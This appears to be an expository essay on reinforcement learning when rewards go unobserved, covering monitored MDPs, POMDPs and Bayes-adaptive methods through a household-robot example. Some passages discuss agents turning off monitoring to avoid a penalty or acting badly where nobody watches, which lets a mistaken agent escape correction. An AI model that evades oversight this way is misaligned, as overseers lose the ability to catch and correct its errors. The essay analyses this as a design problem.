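# Unobservable Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: Part of the Problem or Part of the Agent's Solution?

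## Rewards, observations and what counts as the problem

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the world around it changes, and it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. Over many rounds, the agent shifts towards actions that bring a higher total reward. The standard theory assumes that the agent receives the reward every time. Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, call this assumption a tenet of the field and list some ordinary situations in which it fails: the person who gives the rewards is away, a sensor is limited or broken, or the rewards are unavailable once the system is in use.

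A household robot's owner gives it good marks for clean dishes and bad marks for water on the floor. One afternoon, while she is out, the robot spills water and gets no mark. She would have given it a bad mark had she been home, and the floor is just as wet without her. It may be dry by evening, in which case she won't complain later either. Most people would still say the robot did badly. But the usual mathematics allows only one number for the reward at each step, so somebody has to decide whether that number represents the bad mark the spill deserved or the fact that the robot got no mark. One option is to include the owner's absence in the definition of the task. The other is to leave the definition unchanged and let the robot work out what a missing mark means.

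### The formal vocabulary

The standard statement of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states (where the robot is, what it carries, how wet the floor is), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for each action. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return, and the discounted return from time $t$ is

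$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters.

In an MDP the agent sees the state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only an observation, which depends on the state but may not fully reveal it. A robot's camera, for example, might show the kitchen floor but not the leak behind the dishwasher. The agent then has to act on its history, meaning all its actions and observations so far, or on a belief, meaning the probability of each state given that history. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) stress that hidden rewards are a different problem from hidden states. They study monitored MDPs, which add to the task a process that determines when the agent sees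 the reward. In such a task, a robot can know exactly where it is and how wet the floor is without knowing what reward it received.

An agent can also be unsure what the task is. Its prior is the probability it gives each candidate task before seeing any evidence, and Bayes' rule updates the prior to a posterior given the evidence. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that its owner minds spills. If she minds, she marks down 90% of the spills she sees. If she doesn't, she still marks down 10%, out of general irritation. After one marked-down spill, the posterior probability that she minds is $0.45/(0.45+0.05) = 0.9$. Another spill while nobody is home leaves it at 0.9, provided that her being out is unrelated to whether she minds spills.

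Regret measures how much the agent's ignorance costs. Over $T$ steps it is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy of a reference agent that knew the true task from the start. Both sums run over the rewards that the actions really earn. An outsider who knows the task can therefore compute the regret of an agent that has no means of computing it.

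### Three things called reward

The formulas above use one letter for the reward, but once the owner leaves the house, three quantities must be distinguished. The environment reward is what the action earns under the task, whether or not anyone sees it. The observed reward is what the learner receives in its place, either a number or the symbol ⊥ for a missing reward. The third is the value the agent itself assigns to the step, which comes from its reward model, a learned estimate of the environment reward.

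Suppose the robot makes ten trips with the dishes and spills on every one, and each spill has a reward of −1. The owner is home for four of the trips, so the observed rewards are four numbers and six blanks, which can't be totaled until the blanks are given a value. If the robot counts each blank as zero, it calculates a total of −4. If it fills each blank with the average of the rewards it has seen, it calculates −10. The environment rewards total −10 in both cases.

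A missing reward is easy to confuse with a reward of zero, which is common in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe a robot that collects soda cans in an office. It gets +1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and zero most of the time. A zero means that the robot neither collected a can nor needed rescue, whereas a missing reward leaves both possibilities open.

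Once the three quantities are distinguished, the question of whether missing rewards belong to the problem or to the agent's solution becomes several independent questions.

- Does the objective count rewards that nobody sees?
- Does the statement of the task include the process that hides them (the owner's comings and goings, the sensor's faults)?
- Who decides what to make of a missing value, the person who states the task or the agent?

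Someone can hold that the unseen spill counts and still deny that the owner's timetable belongs in the mathematics, or write down the full timetable without specifying how an agent should treat a blank. Whether unseen events should count depends on the task. If a robot performs in a stage magic act, a fumble that the audience cannot see does no harm, so its objective should count only seen events. That objective would be wrong for dishes and floors, because the best policy under it includes spilling where nobody looks.

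*Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) points out that POMDPs never assumed observable rewards. By definition, the agent's history in a POMDP contains actions and observations but no rewards, and the reward is used to rank behaviours by how well they solve the task. Classical methods for solving POMDPs take the reward function as given, so a planner can work out the expected reward of each action from its belief and loses nothing if no reward ever arrives. The owner's absence is a difficulty only for a learner that has to discover the function from the rewards it receives.

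### Why the reward sits outside the agent

Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's environment therefore includes its motors and sensors, and also the computation of its reward, even if that computation runs inside the robot's body. They place the reward computation outside the agent because it defines the task, and an agent that could change it at will could give itself the maximum reward without doing the task.

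The rule does not concern what the agent knows. An agent may know a lot, or even everything, about how its rewards depend on states and actions and still face a hard problem, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

Sutton and Barto's rule classifies two of the three quantities in the spill example fairly clearly. The environment reward is outside the agent. The estimate is inside, because the agent can revise its reward model freely, so the estimate cannot be the standard by which anyone judges the agent. The observed reward is harder to classify because the robot can influence it, for instance by covering a camera or by trying clumsier actions only when the owner is out. But the robot has this influence only through its actions, and it cannot choose what effects those actions have. It influences the wetness of the floor in the same way, so under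 the rule the camera and the owner's timetable are part of the environment. The rule does not settle how much of the environment a good task statement has to specify.

Some researchers put the evaluation inside the agent. In their view, the environment only moves from state to state, and the agent computes a reward from what it perceives. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) compares this arrangement with an external reward, which lets people judge several agents fairly against one standard. Internal rewards remove that standard, but whoever builds the environment no longer has to design a reward as well. Even with internal rewards, as Mathewson describes them, the agent cannot rewrite its reward function within its own lifetime, because an outer process of evolutionary search constructs it, so the two camps more or less agree that the agent does not control its reward.

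The textbook picture of reinforcement learning has a single arrow labelled "reward" running from environment to agent. The arrow represents both the standard that sets the agent's goal and the message that delivers its score. There is no need to separate the two as long as the agent receives every reward.

### The word "received"

Reward has the same double role in Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004), which holds that whatever people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected cumulative sum of a "received scalar signal" (a scalar is a single number). Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) states exactly which conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming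 or refuting it.

They start from preferences, defining a goal as a ranking of histories or, where chance plays a part, of probability distributions over histories. The first four of their five axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical axioms for rational choice under uncertainty. The ranking must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third option must not reverse their order. If an option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good as that option. A ranking with these properties has a utility function $u$ whose expected value reproduces it.

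Utility is not yet reward. One could define the reward of a step as the change in utility it brings, but computing that change may require a memory of the entire history. The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes the need. It requires that putting the same transition $t$ (one observation and one action) in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ only rescales the strength of the preference between them:

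$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

The main theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a reward function $r$ and a discount function $\gamma$, both depending only on the latest transition, such that $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for every history $h$.

Some goals fail the test. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already shown in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no reward of this memoryless kind can express certain tasks. In one such task, the agent has two states and two actions and must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Bowling and colleagues trace that failure to a violation of the fifth axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals with incomparable or incommensurable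 parts. These results all concern whether a suitable reward function exists. The word "received" raises the separate question of whether the reward's values reach the learner.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish between subjective and objective goals. With subjective goals, the reward is part of the agent's observation, or the agent can compute it from its observation. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who has a separate stream of observations and sends the agent a signal based on them. The designer may observe more than the agent does. The household robot fits the objective case because the owner has the preferences and supplies the marks.

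The definition fits badly, though, once the owner goes out. In the objective case, the reward is a function of the designer's observations. Taken literally, this means the reward can't penalise a spill that dries before the owner comes home, because she never observes it. Kazemipour and colleagues take the opposite view of a nearly identical case. They write that when a human supervisor leaves, the task has not changed, because the human, if present, would still give the same rewards. Their claim relies on a hypothetical observer, whereas the definition uses only the owner's actual observations.

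The theorem can accommodate this. Its proof needs sequences of transitions from some countable set, and that set could be a complete record of events in the kitchen that nobody has. A reward function over such a record exists under the same five axioms, and it penalises the spill, but nobody receives the signal in the ordinary sense. So the hypothesis, even granted in full, doesn't settle the question of unseen rewards, because a person first has to decide whether the preferences are about what happens or about what somebody sees happen. For the robot, "what happens" seems to me clearly right, but only in the sense that any owner would say so if asked.

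### Observed by whom

The word "agent" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the policy alone or the policy together with the learning algorithm. In much of deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in an observation, such as a camera image, and outputs probabilities for the actions. The environment then returns the next image and a reward. The network receives only the image, while the learning algorithm, a separate piece of code, later uses the reward to adjust the network's weights. The policy therefore has access to the reward only when the observation shows it, as when a video game displays the score on screen. Baisero and Amato note that rewards are often available during training and absent when the system runs. This makes no difference to a policy with frozen weights and no reward input, because only the learning algorithm used the reward.

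Some designs do feed the reward to the policy, which changes what the policy can do. Izadi and Precup (2005) argued in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that rewards carry evidence about the hidden state that the usual belief update ignores. Their update uses this evidence, and it improved speed and solution quality on several standard test problems.

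In an example from Baisero and Amato, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns a reward for loading at one end if it is empty, and for unloading at the other if it is full. Its observations depend only on its position, not on whether it carries a load. There are ten states, five positions with and without the load, but five numbers are enough to predict every future observation. Two histories can therefore lead to the same predictions about future observations but different future rewards. An agent that saw its rewards could tell from them whether it had just picked up a load, while one that did not would have to remember where it had been and know the rules of the task. Baisero and Amato treat these as different tasks, because an agent solving a POMDP is not generally allowed to base its behaviour on rewards.

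Here, "agent" means the learning algorithm and the policy together, and a reward is missing only when neither receives it. It is normal for a policy network to have no reward input, as long as the learning algorithm receives the reward. On the afternoon of the spill, the reward is missing because no part of the robot receives it.

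## The argument for writing missing rewards into the problem

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, use the household robot to argue that absent judges and broken sensors "should be part of the problem specification". They warn that the agent can fail in the real world if designers leave these things out. They want a framework in which the agent pursues rewards even when it cannot see them, may have to act to see them, can learn how the process that hides them works, and can handle distorted rewards. So they answer yes to two of the questions that the spill raises, whether unseen rewards count and whether the task specification should include whatever hides them. They leave the third question, how to interpret a missing reward, to the agent.

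### The monitored MDP

A monitored MDP, or Mon-MDP, joins two processes. One is the environment, an ordinary MDP. The other is the monitor, which has its own states, actions, transition function and reward function, and also controls what the agent sees of the environment reward. Written out, a Mon-MDP is a list of ten items. Each process contributes four: its states $\mathcal{S}$, its actions $\mathcal{A}$, its transition function $\mathcal{P}$ and its reward function $\mathcal{R}$. The other two are the discount factor $\gamma$ and an item $\mathcal{M}$ that connects the processes. In the formulas, a superscript $e$ marks the environment and a superscript $m$ marks the monitor. For the household robot, the parts might look like this:

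| | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| States $\mathcal{S}$ | where the robot is, what it carries, how wet the floor is | where the owner is, whether the camera works |
| Actions $\mathcal{A}$ | walk, carry, wash | call the owner, do nothing |
| Next state $\mathcal{P}$ depends on | environment state and action | state and action of both monitor and environment |
| Reward $\mathcal{R}$ depends on | environment state and action | monitor state and action |
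| Does the agent see the reward? | only what the monitor passes on | always |

Events in the environment can affect the monitor. For example, a loud crash can bring the owner downstairs. But the monitor doesn't affect what happens to the floor or what a spill is worth.

The remaining item, $\mathcal{M}$, is the monitor function. It takes the environment reward together with the monitor's state and action, and returns the observed reward:

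$$\hat{r}^{e}_t \sim \mathcal{M}(r^{e}_t, s^{m}_t, a^{m}_t), \qquad \hat{r}^{e}_t \in \mathbb{R} \cup \{\bot\}.$$

The monitor returns either a number or ⊥, and which one it returns may be partly random. The definition doesn't require the number to be correct, so a faulty sensor that reports −1 for everything is also a monitor. A monitor is truthful if every number it returns equals the environment reward, and most of the theory assumes a truthful monitor.

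At each step the agent chooses a joint action, one part for the environment and one for the monitor. Its goal is to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\,\big(r^{e}_t + r^{m}_t\big),$$

although it receives $\hat{r}^{e}_t$ in place of $r^{e}_t$. The monitor reward $r^{m}_t$ is often a cost, such as the price of disturbing somebody, but it can be positive, and the designer sets it with an eye to the behaviour she wants.

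The monitor function does not appear in this sum, so Parisi and colleagues conclude that every Mon-MDP has an optimal policy, however much the monitor hides. Even if $\mathcal{M}$ returns ⊥ on every step, an optimal policy exists, but the agent has no way to find it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling recover the ordinary MDP, the opposite extreme, as a special case by giving the monitor one state, one action and a reward of zero, and having it show the agent every environment reward.

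Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with a tray of dishes, and its owner is upstairs. The robot knows both facts, because an agent in a Mon-MDP sees the states of both the environment and the monitor. In one time step, it rushes the tray to the sink and calls the owner, spilling water on the way. The environment reward is −1, and the monitor reward is −0.2 because the owner dislikes interruptions. The monitor function takes −1, "upstairs" and "call", and returns ⊥, since she can't see the kitchen floor from upstairs. So the robot receives (⊥, −0.2), while the return that defines its task goes down by 1.2. Then both states change, as the floor is now wet and the owner comes down to the kitchen. If the robot spills again on the next step without calling, it receives (−1, 0). The monitor needs its own state because the call lowered the return by 0.2 at one step but produced no information until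 the next.

### The case for a separate monitor

The simplest argument for writing missing rewards into the problem is that the owner's absence doesn't change the job. She still wants a dry floor while she is at work, just as the human supervisor in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* would have given the same rewards if she had stayed. This is hard to dispute for household chores, but it supports only part of the claim. To make an unseen spill count, a designer needs an environment reward for every state and action, which an ordinary MDP already has. The argument doesn't justify adding a monitor with states, actions and dynamics.

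A second argument is that the agent can misinterpret a missing reward. The owner's silence about a spill she never saw doesn't mean she wouldn't mind it. Parisi and colleagues illustrate the danger with three places, A, B and C, in a row. A round trip between A and B earns −10 on one leg and +2 on the other. A round trip between B and C earns −1 and +1. The agent can ask to see the reward for any move without penalty, and sees ⊥ if it doesn't ask. If it gives enough weight to future rewards, its best policy is to go back and forth between B and C, for a total of 0 per trip. But if it counts ⊥ as zero, it can make the trip between A and B look like +2 and the trip between B and C look like +1 by asking only on the legs with positive rewards. It then chooses the trip between A and B, and loses 8 each time.

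The symbol ⊥ guards against this mistake, because nobody can add it to a sum by accident, but it doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. A missing reward is also sometimes informative. Suppose an owner watches every trip the robot makes with the dishes but only complains. A hurried trip goes well half of the time, worth +1, and badly the other half, worth −1. The robot sees an accurate −1 for each bad trip and ⊥ for each good one. If it ignores the blanks, it concludes that a hurried trip is worth −1 on average, when the true average is 0. If it knows that she only complains, it can read each blank as +1 and get the average right.

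The definition allows such an owner, because the monitor function takes the environment reward as an input. But the robot can't identify her from the marks it receives. A different owner, for whom every hurried trip is worth −1 and who looks up at random half of the time, would produce the same mixture of marks and blanks. So somebody has to tell the robot something about when blanks occur. This seems a stronger reason to include the hiding process in the task than the slogan that silence is not indifference, since a blank means different things under different monitors.

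Parisi and colleagues rely most on the separation between the two processes. They say it lets the agent know that hiding spilled water does not avoid the negative reward. Because the environment reward depends only on the environment's state and action, the agent's reward model can be a table with one entry for "spill in the kitchen" and none for "spill in the kitchen, owner out". When the owner sees a spill and marks it −1, the agent records that value in the table and also applies it when she is away. Covering the camera changes what the robot sees but not the reward it earns, so a robot that pursues the stated objective gains nothing by covering it to avoid bad marks.

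The agent may still have a reason to turn the camera off if monitoring carries a penalty. In one of the test tasks in Parisi and colleagues, an agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and loses 0.2 reward for each step that monitoring is on. A button in one corner switches monitoring on and off. If monitoring is on at the start, the optimal policy is to switch it off on the way to the goal. This is reasonable for an agent that already knows which cells are bad. But an agent that is confidently wrong about the cells faces the same penalty and would also switch monitoring off, and then nothing would correct its mistake. The designer can change the penalty or reward the agent for being monitored. But the separation removes only the motive to hide bad work, and any penalty for monitoring creates a new motive to avoid it.

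A separate monitor also lets the designer specify exactly what the agent knows at the start. She can give the robot her timetable and let it learn the value of its actions, or make it learn both. The algorithm in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* learns faster when it knows the monitor in advance. An agent with a model of the monitor can also plan its experiments, trying unfamiliar chores while the owner is at home and sticking to familiar ones while she is out. These advantages make a separate monitor convenient, but they don't prove that it is necessary. An agent with an undivided state could also learn that blanks are common at some times and rare at others, and a designer could give it the timetable as a prior.

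The last argument is that the robot can reuse what it has learned when only part of the problem changes. If the owner moves to a house with cameras in every room, the robot can keep what it knows about spills and learn only the new monitor. If she gives it new chores in the old house, it can keep what it knows about her movements. One important case is a robot that trains under supervision and then moves to a home where nobody ever marks its work.

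There is some evidence for a related kind of transfer. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a plant-watering agent in a room where it could see rewards only in the left half, and it also watered the plants in the right half properly. When they put cacti in the right half, where the agent loses a point it never sees for watering one, it watered those too. Separating the environment from the monitor was still valid in both rooms, because being watched didn't change what a plant or a cactus needed. The agent's mistake was about the environment, since it treated a cactus like a plant. Parisi and colleagues anticipated this problem. They note that a robot that gets feedback while washing dishes but never while watering plants has to learn both that spills are bad regardless of the monitor and that a spill near the plants resembles one near the sink. Their framework covers the first of these, but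 the second depends on how well the agent generalises. The plant experiments also didn't replace one monitor with another, so the claim about moving house remains untested.

### What the other framings lose

A designer who dislikes the extra machinery has several simpler options, one of which is delayed reward. The robot gets no reward when it spills, and a penalty when the owner comes home to a wet floor. Parisi and colleagues object that the reward then depends on something that happened long before, which breaks the Markov property unless the state includes a record of the robot's earlier actions. The robot also has to work out which of the afternoon's many actions led to the penalty. Discounting weakens the penalty too. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of −1 that arrives 20 steps late has a present value of about −0.12, so a spill just after she leaves counts much less than one just before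 she returns. If the floor dries in time, or the robot spills only where she won't look, there is no penalty. For an owner who cares only about what she finds when she gets home, that is the right task and a Mon-MDP would be the wrong one. But if she minds the spill itself, delayed reward fails to penalize the spills she never discovers.

Another option is to keep the immediate reward and merge everything into one state, so that "wet floor, owner in" and "wet floor, owner out" become separate states. This is mathematically valid, but the task no longer specifies that the two have the same reward. Suppose there are 100 environment states and 10 monitor states, with rewards visible in only one of the 10. The merged task has 1,000 states, and in 900 of them an agent that learns each state separately never sees an environment reward. If the designer keeps the two processes apart, the reward table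 needs only 100 states, and the agent can fill in every entry for actions it tries while monitored. Parisi and colleagues concede that an agent could compensate for the merging if its way of representing states led it to treat the two wet floors alike. They add that building in that tendency is itself a challenge. Doing so would also put the same assumption into the agent instead of the task.

One could go further and make the reward a function of a hidden state, which turns the task into a POMDP. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* presents this as the natural starting point, but notes that the resulting problem is in general unlearnable, even under assumptions that rule out traps (mistakes the agent can never undo). Mon-MDPs can also be unlearnable, as when the monitor always returns ⊥, but a designer can inspect the monitor function to see which rewards the agent could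 ever observe. Parisi and colleagues add that an agent that sees its state but not its reward can still explore deliberately.

Replacing the missing rewards with zeros turns the task into a sparse-reward problem, a well-studied type in which most steps earn zero and informative rewards are rare. But the standard remedies for rare rewards may not work for rewards the agent cannot see. In *Beyond Optimism*, Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show why, using a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large coin at the right. The agent starts one cell from the small coin. It sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button somewhere in the corridor, and pushing the button carries a penalty.

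Many learning algorithms explore by optimism, assuming that an untried action gives a high reward until they observe otherwise. This works in the corridor when every reward is visible. The agent takes the small coin, sees a small reward, lowers its estimate and tries the other end. When the rewards are hidden, the agent sees ⊥ after taking the small coin, so its estimate stays high. It still values both coins equally, so it returns forever to the small one, which is closer. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without touching the button, but the agent can't learn this unless it pushes the button at least once, which it always judges to be a waste.

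In a second version of the corridor, the empty cells carry visible penalties that grow with distance from the large coin, so rewards are dense and informative almost everywhere. The optimistic agent still takes the small coin, because that ends the penalties soonest. Extra bonuses for visiting unfamiliar places, a common remedy for sparse rewards, may send the agent to the button more often, but they can't replace the value of a coin. Describing the problem as one of sparse rewards therefore misses the difference between a reward of zero and a reward the agent doesn't observe.

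The Mon-MDP is most closely related to active reinforcement learning, in which the agent can accept a penalty to see its reward. As Parisi and colleagues describe that work, the agent chooses whether to ask, the penalty for asking never changes, and the answer is always exact. A Mon-MDP with one monitor state and two monitor actions reproduces this, and it is all a designer needs for a labelling service that answers every query at a flat fee. But this setup cannot represent a call that fails because the owner is out, or a button that the robot must cross the room to reach. Nor can it represent another of their test tasks, in which a random one of several monitors is on at each step and the agent sees its reward only if it asks that one.

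### The assumption behind the separation

The benefits of the separation all depend on defining the environment reward so that it takes no input from the monitor. A reward model with no entry for the owner's location can't represent a reward that depends on it, so the agent would conclude that the monitor doesn't affect the reward whether or not that was true. "Learns" is therefore the wrong word when Parisi and colleagues write of their grid tasks that "the agent learns that the monitor does not change the environment reward".

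More experience wouldn't help either. Suppose every spill in one house is worth −1, while in another a spill is worth −1 when the owner is in and 0 when she is out. The robot sees marks only when she is in, so its records from the two houses are identical. It could check whether a spill in front of the owner earns the same mark as a spill in front of a camera, because it sees both marks. For spills that nobody sees, it can rely only on what the designer specified. She specified the first house when she made her own whereabouts part of the monitor.

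That choice can be wrong. Suppose vacuuming is worth +2 for the clean carpet, but the noise subtracts 3 if the owner is at home. The robot sees −1 when it vacuums while she is in, and ⊥ when it vacuums while she is out. If the designer treats the owner's whereabouts as part of the monitor, the robot's model has a single reward for vacuuming, −1. The robot therefore never vacuums, even when the house is empty and vacuuming would be worth +2. The same assumption that makes it handle spills correctly keeps it from doing a useful job, and it will never see a reward that contradicts the −1.

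So if the separation is false, the arguments for it prove little about the actual task. A missing reward is still not a reward of zero, and the agent should still be judged on rewards it doesn't observe as well as those it does. But it can no longer safely apply what it learns under supervision to unsupervised periods, and an agent that relies on the separation is worse off than one that treats unobserved rewards as unknown.

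Parisi and colleagues could best reply that the designer should have included the owner's whereabouts in the environment's state. By their definition, that state includes anything that affects the environment reward, and the owner's whereabouts affect the value of vacuuming. The monitor can still stop showing rewards one step after she leaves, because its dynamics may depend on the environment's state. Vacuuming while the owner is out then has its own entry, which stays empty, and this is better than the agent being confident that the reward is −1.

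Moving the owner into the environment's state rescues the definition, but it also splits the entry for spills. The robot's experience of spilling in front of her no longer covers spilling alone, so the designer is back to the merged state. To let experience carry over for spills but not for vacuuming, the designer has to add that the reward for spills does not depend on where the owner is. The useful content is the list of what each reward depends on. The two-process layout is a compact way to write that list when every reward depends on the same things.

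Parisi and colleagues could also answer that designers always stipulate rewards. Nobody expects a chess program to discover for itself that checkmate is good. Likewise, whether unseen spills matter is for the owner to decide, and somebody has to supply the answer because no record can distinguish the two houses. This is convincing when the reward expresses a wish, but less so when it measures an effect in the world. Suppose a care robot's reward is a patient's comfort, which it can see only when a nurse is in the room to report it. If the patient is calmer with a nurse there, comfort depends on the monitor, whatever the designer stipulates. The designer is then guessing at a fact, and nothing the robot observes in the unmonitored hours can show that the guess is wrong.

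The distorted marks in the definition raise a different problem, because the task stays fixed and only the message changes. Suppose the monitor in the example with A, B and C clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning. Then −10 arrives as −1 and +2 arrives as +1, and the two round trips look equally good even to an agent that asks about every move. A designer who writes the monitor into the task can record the clipping there. This doesn't settle whether an agent can still learn well, but Parisi and colleagues suggest that a monitor's truthfulness may not be strictly necessary, and that an agent without a truthful monitor might need to hold a belief about its rewards.

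A belief could also separate the two houses. The robot could start with a probability of 0.95 that it lives in the house where every spill is bad and 0.05 that it lives in the other. An unseen spill then has an expected value of −0.95, which is its perceived effective reward, and the robot can plan with that number. The marks it receives will never change these probabilities, because they are equally likely in both houses. A designer who writes the separation into the task also assumes that the robot lives in the first house, but with a probability of 1.

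## The argument for leaving missing rewards to the agent

An opponent of the monitored MDP can agree that the unseen spill counts and object only to the extra formalism. People often make decisions about things they will never see, and decision theory has an old method for doing so, which is to list the possibilities, give each one a probability, and choose the action with the best average result. On this view, the robot needs a reasonable estimate of a spill's value and should act on it whether or not a mark arrives, so it doesn't need a special kind of task for the afternoons when its owner is out.

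### Planning without a reward signal

Planners for POMDPs already work this way. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, look for good strategies "given a complete model of the environment", and in the lecture slides *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto list the reward function as part of the model. If the planner's belief $b$ gives state $s$ the probability $b(s)$, the expected reward of an action $a$ is

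$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Suppose there may be a leak behind the dishwasher, where the robot's camera can't see. Running the dishwasher is worth +1 if there is no leak and −4 if there is one, and leaving it off is worth 0. If the robot gives the leak a probability of 0.3, running the dishwasher has an expected reward of $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-4) = -0.5$, so the robot should leave it off. If an hour without dripping lowers the probability to 0.1, the expected reward rises to +0.5 and the robot should run it. Nobody has to tell the robot how well it did, because it knew the reward for each outcome from the beginning.

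Without those numbers, even a robot with a perfect view behind the dishwasher couldn't decide what to do, because it would know there was a leak but not how bad a leak is. This difference between planning and learning probably explains why researchers disagree about whether POMDP rewards are visible. Mohammedalamen and Bowling describe POMDPs as having hidden states and observed rewards, which suits a learner, whereas Baisero and Amato's reading suits a planner.

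A learner can become a planner, though, if it treats the unknown reward function as another hidden part of the state. Let $\theta$ be what the robot doesn't know about its rewards. In the simplest case, $\theta$ has two values, "the owner minds spills" and "she doesn't". The robot's full state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the designer can write down the reward for every pair in advance: a spill is worth −1 if she minds and 0 if she doesn't. The robot doesn't know the value of $\theta$, just as it didn't know the state of the floor behind the dishwasher. $\theta$ is unusual only in that it never changes. The state also includes the owner's location, and the robot treats her marks and silences as observations.

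Any monitored MDP becomes a POMDP given a prior over its unknown parts, so missing rewards don't strictly require a new formalism. *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* describes the POMDP as possibly the most general representation for single-agent planning under uncertainty, which is consistent with this.

But the robot still needs the information in the monitor. To learn anything from a mark or a blank, it must know how likely that observation is under each value of $\theta$, and these probabilities contain the same information as the monitor function. The designer has moved that information from the definition of the task to the agent's prior, where a mistake will do just as much damage.

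### The belief as part of the state

The Bayes-adaptive MDP removes the hidden variable altogether. The agent has a prior over the MDPs it might be in, and its new state, called a hyperstate, combines its ordinary state with its current belief about which MDP it is in. After each action, the ordinary state changes and the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. The agent always knows its own belief, so the new MDP is fully observable. Its optimal policy needs no separate rule for exploration, because informative actions lead to hyperstates in which the agent can choose better.

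*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) uses this construction for rewards that an agent can see only if it pays. Its opening example is a medical trial of two cheap treatments, in which each further patient costs £5,000 because doctors must evaluate whether the treatment worked. After 200 patients, the measured difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth the money, but the usual theory of such trials doesn't account for that cost.

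In their version of the problem, the agent makes two choices at each step, an ordinary action $a_t$ and a decision $i_t$ to pay ($i_t = 1$) or not ($i_t = 0$). With a price $c$ for each look, its return is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \big[\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t) - c\, i_t\big].$$

Rewards the agent didn't pay to see still count toward its return. When it doesn't pay, it receives ⊥ and doesn't update its belief about the rewards. With that small change, the problem reduces to a Bayes-adaptive MDP in which both the rewards and the transitions are uncertain. The agent can skip the update because its own decision not to pay is the only reason the reward is missing. Skipping it would be a mistake with the owner who only complains, because that owner's silence is evidence about the reward.

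In the dishes example, suppose a slow trip always earns a reward of 0, while a hurried trip always earns +1 in some homes and always −1 in others. The robot assigns a probability of 0.4 to being in a home where hurrying earns +1. Asking the owner reduces the robot's reward by 0.5. The expected reward for a hurried trip is −0.2, so a robot that never asks should always go slowly and will earn 0.

A robot that hurries once and asks expects to lose 0.7 on that trip. But with a probability of 0.4 it learns that hurrying is worth +1, and can then hurry on every remaining trip. Over $T$ trips, its expected total is $-0.7 + 0.4(T-1)$. This is −0.3 for two trips and +0.1 for three, so asking is worthwhile if the robot has at least three trips. For ten trips, the expected total is 2.9. The robot needs no curiosity bonus to reach this conclusion, and it asks at most once because the first answer tells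 it whether to hurry on later trips.

Such a robot can also work out which missing rewards it can ignore. Schulze and Evans present two small tasks in which the agent has a real choice at only one state. In Late Fork, the choice comes at the end of a path the agent has to follow, so it should pay to see the rewards at the fork and ignore the rest. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and every later reward affects which branch is better, so the agent should pay to see them all. A reward that the agent can't avoid is irrelevant to its decisions, even if it is large and permanently hidden. An agent following a rule to learn as much of the reward function as possible would waste money trying to see it.

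However, solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP is hard, and the usual shortcuts don't work when the agent must give up some reward to observe one. Optimistic exploration, which got stuck at the small coin in the corridor, plans as if its optimistic guesses were true. It never asks to see a reward, because an agent that knew the truth would gain nothing by asking. Thompson sampling fails for the same reason, since it draws one MDP at random from the agent's posterior and acts as if it were real. Simple trial-and-error learners compare taking an action with taking the same action and also asking to see the reward. They find that asking always lowers the reward by $c$, and learn never to ask.

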